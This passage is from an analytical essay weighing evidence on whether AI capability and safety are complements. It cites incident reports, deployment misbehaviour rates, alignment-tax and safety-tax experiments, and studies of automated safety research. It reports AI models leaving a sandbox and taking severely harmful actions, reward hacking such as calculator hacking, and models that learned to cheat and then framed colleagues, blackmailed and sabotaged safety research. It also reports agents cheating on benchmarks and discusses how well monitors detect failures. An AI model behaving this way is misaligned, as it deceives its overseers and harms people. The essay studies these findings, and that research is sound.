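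Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests, so a model at least as capable behaved better on the same task. This comparison is better evidence about propensity than the incident counts, but it does not show that capability caused the improvement. Anthropic had also changed its training, and it thinks additional alignment exercises may explain part of the change. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could differ.

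*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to the incident disclosures but thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. An analyst who plotted these ratings against capability would mistake Anthropic's growing uncertainty for a change in the models.

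This evidence cannot establish whether capability and safety are complements. A weaker model might have been just as willing to break into Hugging Face but unable to leave its sandbox. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and Anthropic had left out those it ships with its products, so the incidents also don't show how often customers would encounter such behaviour. The reports don't show whether the same safety work would have achieved more on a weaker or a stronger model.

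### Rates in ordinary traffic

Samples of ordinary conversations allow a fairer comparison, because the developer can apply the same detection method to successive models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They used a language model to check responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

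GPT-5.4 was at most modestly safer than GPT-5.2 in nine of 20 categories of misbehavior, where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5. In the other eleven, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One of the more common problems was calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (getting credit for a task by unintended means) that had appeared with GPT-5.1. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4.

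The study also offers a way to measure exposure. The researchers took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last response and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. They compared GPT-5.4's behaviour in these conversations with its behaviour in conversations from its own deployment. After they accounted for differences between the simulated and real environments, the change in conversations changed the rate by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. In the example of models A and B, the change in tasks multiplied the rate by about 25.

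Exposure may therefore distort comparisons of chat models much less than that example suggests. But Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Better models are most likely to get longer tasks and wider permissions in those settings, which are also harder to simulate because the result depends on the tools. Even in chat, the researchers predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the real rate. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

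Comparing rates of rare failures requires very large samples. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of distinguishing A's rate of 1 incident per 100,000 short tasks from B's rate of 0.5 would require about 4.6 million tasks from each model. On long tasks, where incidents are 100 times as common, about 46,000 from each would be enough. Records of long, autonomous work are therefore much more informative per task, but they are the records companies least often publish in a form outsiders could use.

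### The minimum for a usable dataset

An analyst needs to know at least four things about each task: what kind of work it was and how long it took, what the model had permission to do, which safeguards were active, and how anyone would have noticed a failure. An analyst who doesn't know the work and the permissions can mistake a capable model's heavier workload for worse behaviour. Without knowing which safeguards were active, the analyst can't separate the model's behaviour from their effect. And if the detection method changed between models, a rising rate of recorded failures could reflect better monitoring.

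The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of an incident to establish much of this, including which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. To calculate a rate, though, analysts need the same facts about tasks on which nothing went wrong. A company could document just a sample of these. If it recorded every incident and one in every 1,000 uneventful tasks, a model with 20 incidents and 4,000 sampled tasks would have done about 4 million tasks, for a rate of 0.5 incidents per 100,000 tasks.

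The detection rate is the hardest of these facts to establish. OpenAI compared an internal monitor with reports from its employees. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate internal attacks on the models. It caught everything employees had separately reported. But employees mostly report failures they can see, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones. Planting known failures of varying subtlety in the traffic would give a better estimate of the detection rate.

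## What have experiments found that change one property and measure the other?

From deployment records, an analyst can only guess whether two models differ because of the work they do, their safeguards or the companies that built them. An experiment removes most of the guesswork. A researcher makes two copies of one model and gives only one of them safety training. The copies have the same developer, release date and budget, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The researcher also decides which copy gets the training and tests both, so it doesn't matter where strong safety researchers prefer to work or which models companies would release.

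That comparison measures a single effect, whereas complementarity concerns how the effect changes with capability. Suppose safety training cuts a strong model's rate of unauthorised actions from 20% to 10%. The researcher must also give the training to a weak model and compare the results. A smaller fall in the weak model's rate would be consistent with complements, and a larger fall with substitutes. Statisticians call the difference between the two effects an interaction. A researcher can also measure it by giving capability training to one model that has had safety training and to one that hasn't.

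Measuring an interaction precisely takes more training runs than measuring a single effect. With the same total number of runs, the estimated interaction has four times the variance, because the researcher has to split the runs among four groups instead of two. That may be one reason most experiments have measured only a single effect.

### The alignment tax in small and large models

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) examined whether aligning language-model assistants makes them less capable. It found that the benefits of modest interventions grew with model size, and that these interventions didn't compromise the performance of large models.

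In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. On tasks such as summarising a text, the trained models invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But they did worse on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the process greatly reduced this loss, and people liked the answers just as much, which means that much of the tax came from the training recipe.

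In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how the effect of RLHF on capability depends on model size. They trained models of different sizes using feedback from people who either asked for help or tried to provoke harmful answers. The training lowered small models' average score on seven tests of language and knowledge, but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. It also made small models worse at programming and large ones better. One would expect this pattern if capability and safety were complements in training.

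However, the training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and helpfulness alone may have produced the bonus. The 52-billion-parameter model did slightly better at programming when prompted with a few examples of code than when trained with RLHF, so the training may mostly have brought out skill that the model already had.

Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates harmlessness better. They trained preference models, which predict which of two answers a person would choose, to minimise

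total error = error on helpfulness + λ × error on harmlessness

When Bai and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let them learn a different standard for each. This is fairly good evidence of complementarity, although most of the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which they acknowledge may have favoured the large models in their RLHF results.

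A little safety work can also make up for a lot of capability. Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activations, and measured success with a score where random guessing gets 0.5. Without any harmful examples to learn from, the method scored about 0.85 on the 52-billion-parameter model. With ten harmful examples, it scored 0.86 on a model 4,000 times smaller and 0.94 on the large model.

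### The safety tax on reasoning

The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought comes before each refusal. In the other, SafeChain, long reasoning comes first. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that received harmful answers.

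| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the original, perhaps because it taught the model to stop thinking early. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points. Almost half of that loss came from three questions on AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the true loss is uncertain. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests.

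The table lacks a fourth case, the original model with safety training. But the original gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of questions, so safety training could have lowered that rate by at most 16.7 points, whereas DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning model's rate by 59.6 points. Reasoning and safety therefore look like strong complements when measured by how much safety training helps, but like substitutes when measured by the effort needed to reach a given level of safety, because the original model was safer with no extra training than the reasoning model was after SafeChain. Safety training helped the reasoning model so much only because reasoning training had made it so much less safe. The effort needed is the better guide for forecasting whether safety will get easier.

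Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same original model. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA's science questions and how many points it lost.

| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek 32B | LIMO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy before safety training | 58.6% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Harmful answers before safety training | 60.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% |
| Accuracy lost to DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
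| Harmful answers after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy lost to SafeChain | 7.1 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers after SafeChain | 30.8% | 42.1% | 30.5% |

With DirectRefusal, the better a model was at reasoning, the more accuracy it lost, as we would expect if capability and safety were substitutes. This pattern did not hold with SafeChain. LIMO lost 8.1 points and became no safer, while the DeepSeek model lost only one point. SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that familiar data reduces accuracy less. If so, the match between a model and its safety data could matter more than the model's capability.

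Some later methods build on this idea. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has models generate their own safety data. This made a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model safer than a standard reinforcement learning method did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and defines the safety tax as how far a model's reasoning falls below its level before safety training.

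If such methods succeed, developers won't have to choose between reasoning and safety. But if the tax is zero for both weak and strong models, the two properties don't interact in this respect. To show complementarity, researchers would have to find that as models become more capable, the tax falls or the same effort produces a larger gain in safety.

### Two ways to train reasoning

Huang and colleagues' three reasoning models were all less safe than the original model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise reports that training models to imitate another model's reasoning made them systematically less safe, whether or not they reasoned at length when answering.

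The damage to safety depends on how developers teach reasoning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to imitate worked solutions with models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. On five sets of harmful requests, imitation raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 24.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2.

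Cho and colleagues explain this by treating a model as choosing among several ways to answer. Reinforcement gives more weight, w, to the ways that succeed more often. If s is the chance that a way of answering is safe, then

change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

Suppose a model answers carefully half the time and hastily the other half. If 90% of its careful answers and 50% of its hasty ones are safe, 70% of its answers are safe overall. If careful and hasty answers succeed equally often, training doesn't change the mix, and safety stays at 70%. If training gives hasty answers three times as much weight as careful ones, the model answers hastily 75% of the time, and safety falls to 60%.

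The average result makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was for models that had already learned to refuse, because it includes mathematics models that began with very high rates of harmful answers and improved. On the largest test, which had 1,000 requests, an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning. Chance is unlikely to explain that increase, but it was much smaller than the increase to 50.3% in s1.1-32B, which started from the same model but was trained by imitation. The imitation models may also have improved more at reasoning. Cho and colleagues say reinforcement learning maintained or modestly improved reasoning, whereas s1.1-32B gained 22.6 points in Huang and colleagues' tests.

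Cho and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, so their results can be used to test whether the effect of this training depends on model size. Averaged across the five sets of requests, the harmful rate rose by 1.3 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger one. On the largest set alone, it rose by 2.8 points in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. Which model had the greater increase therefore depends on the requests, and the experiment doesn't support a general claim that larger models keep their safety better.

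Reasoning can also change a model's behaviour without further training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* examined ten models that can answer with or without long reasoning. Reasoning helped OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and GLM-4.5-Air resist some jailbreaks, but it made several Qwen3 models more vulnerable. Reasoning and safety training would be complements if reasoning helped most in models with good safety training. But these models differ in many other ways, and nobody varied their safety training.

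### Models that learn to cheat

Training becomes more dangerous when unsafe behaviour earns a higher reward. In 2025, Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during its production training. The models then misbehaved on unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that this misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research. It adds that the most reliable way to prevent the wider misbehaviour was to tell models during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

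Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They told the models about several ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents such as invented news articles. When models learned to cheat, the effect on their other behaviour varied greatly. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a human colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials, but did much less harm on other tests. The table gives average rates of misalignment across six tests for individual training runs.

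| How models learned about the cheats | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4.0%, 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Synthetic documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 6.3%, 5.7% |
| Both | 10.1%, 14.8% | 5.6% |

The larger Olmo model was usually less misaligned, but these rates alone don't measure an interaction. In the experiments with documents, the 7-billion-parameter model became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers removed the opportunities to cheat, so cheating caused only part of its high rate. The increase over this control was clearer in the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger GPT-OSS model became only a little more misaligned after learning to cheat from the prompt, and its misalignment fell when the researchers used both methods. OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models for public use, so earlier safety training may have protected them.

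Jose and Stastny obtained a more consistent result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model to pass the faulty tests in 103 coding problems, which it could do by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured misalignment with Petri, a tool in which one model probes another through long conversations, and with tests for blackmail and framing a colleague. Misalignment increased only in runs where the model learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about the same on these measures as models that hadn't learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from these prompts, so the benefit may depend on the model or the training setup.

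A safety measure can also backfire. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. After learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the model without the documents. Yet it endorsed the documents' view when questioned, so a test that only asked about its beliefs would have suggested that the measure had worked.

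These experiments show that developers can damage safety by rewarding the wrong behaviour. They provide much less evidence about capability, since a model that learns to skip its tests hasn't become a better programmer. More capable models may find more ways to cheat without help, which would be a reason to expect capability and safety to be substitutes. But the models in both studies were told about the cheats, so neither study tested this.

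### Whether people value the combination

Experiments provide less evidence on whether buyers value safety more in capable models. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, people preferred answers from the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred the trained 175-billion-parameter model's answers to the original's in 85% of comparisons. The training was therefore valuable in a small model and could outweigh a hundredfold difference in size.

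But people mostly valued useful answers, and the study's models weren't trained to refuse harmful requests. To test complementarity in value, a developer could offer customers a weak and a strong model, each with and without additional safety training, and randomly vary the prices to see whether customers would pay more for safety in the strong model than in the weak one. The task should be one where mistakes harm the customer, because customers may have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people.

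### Automated safety researchers

Capable models could also make safety research cheaper by doing some of it themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared the results. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

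The best method for each failure improved the target model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. A method with a small safety tax could still pass this check, because they rejected a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval for one of these scores fell below the original score. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, for example, a method could lower the score by about 4 points and still pass.

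For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result benefited from luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents had a clearer advantage in cost, since each used about $4 of computing an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

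The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to an automated monitor. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have been more successful.

This is good evidence that a capable model can help with safety research when it can use a benchmark to check whether it has succeeded. But Chen and colleagues didn't give the same job to weaker agents, so they measured the effect at only one level of capability. They also used a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, but that job was different too, so comparing the two experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of the agents' capability. Other researchers could use the published code to repeat the original experiment with several generations of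 agents, each with the same time and computing budget.

Even if stronger agents did better, safety might still fall behind capability. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly because feedback on capability is easier to get. If a new model makes safety research twice as fast and capability research four times as fast, safety researchers will have less time to prepare for each new level of capability.

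### The dispute over frontier models

In 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. On this view, some dangers appear only in highly capable models, and some remedies work only on them. Bai and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument. Alignment training made large models more capable, but a researcher with access only to small models would have concluded that it made models less capable.

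Critics reply that theory and weaker models are enough for much of the important work, and that building stronger models creates new dangers faster than it helps address them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* in 2023 that capability was far ahead of alignment. By a language model's count, 2.7% of safety papers depend on frontier models, which supports the critics' first claim. This share was 6.5% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025, so dependence doesn't seem to be growing.

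The same data support Anthropic to some extent. Frontier companies contributed to 36% of the papers but 52% of the most cited ones, and their papers more often benefited from stronger models. However, their work may attract citations because the companies are famous, and only 6.1% of their papers needed a frontier model. The need was greatest in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, at 8.9%, which makes sense because it is hard to test a defence against sabotage on a model too weak to attempt it.

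Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers need access to the best existing models or need companies to build better ones. If every company paused, researchers could still study existing models. They couldn't study dangers that appear only in stronger models, but the public wouldn't face those dangers either. The case for continuing is stronger if other developers won't pause, or if better research agents would help safety more than the additional capability would hurt it, but we can't establish either by counting past papers.

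An experiment could at least measure how much access to newer models helps safety research. A funder could randomly assign safety teams either the newest models or models from a year earlier, then have outside reviewers judge the results without knowing which models each team used. Including both theory and evaluation projects would show whether access helps one more than the other.

### From small and open models to frontier ones

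Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, though some findings may carry over. Chen and colleagues applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on, and the methods still reduced the target failures. This tests the same safety training at two levels of capability. But the agents had tuned each method to the smaller model, so complementarity could exist even if the larger model improved only as much as the smaller one.

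Other findings carry over less reliably from one model to another. Bai and colleagues found that alignment training reduced capability in small models but increased it in large ones, and they warn that studying only small models could lead to mistaken conclusions. Golechha and colleagues tested open models and couldn't consistently reproduce Anthropic's results on cheating. They don't know how much of this is due to differences in the models or their training.

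Chen and colleagues' test with Sonnet 5 used the models closest to the frontier. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training datasets on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a slightly weaker model produced much of the measured alignment improvement in a stronger one, at least for the ten failures in the audit.

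It isn't clear that the improvement would last. Frontier developers give their models extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive it. Jose and Stastny cite a study in which the effects of alignment training midway through a model's development often disappeared after later training. A frontier developer could check by continuing to train two versions of the same model, one with the additional alignment data and one without, and auditing both at the end. Repeating this at several model sizes would also show whether the safety gains last better in more capable models.
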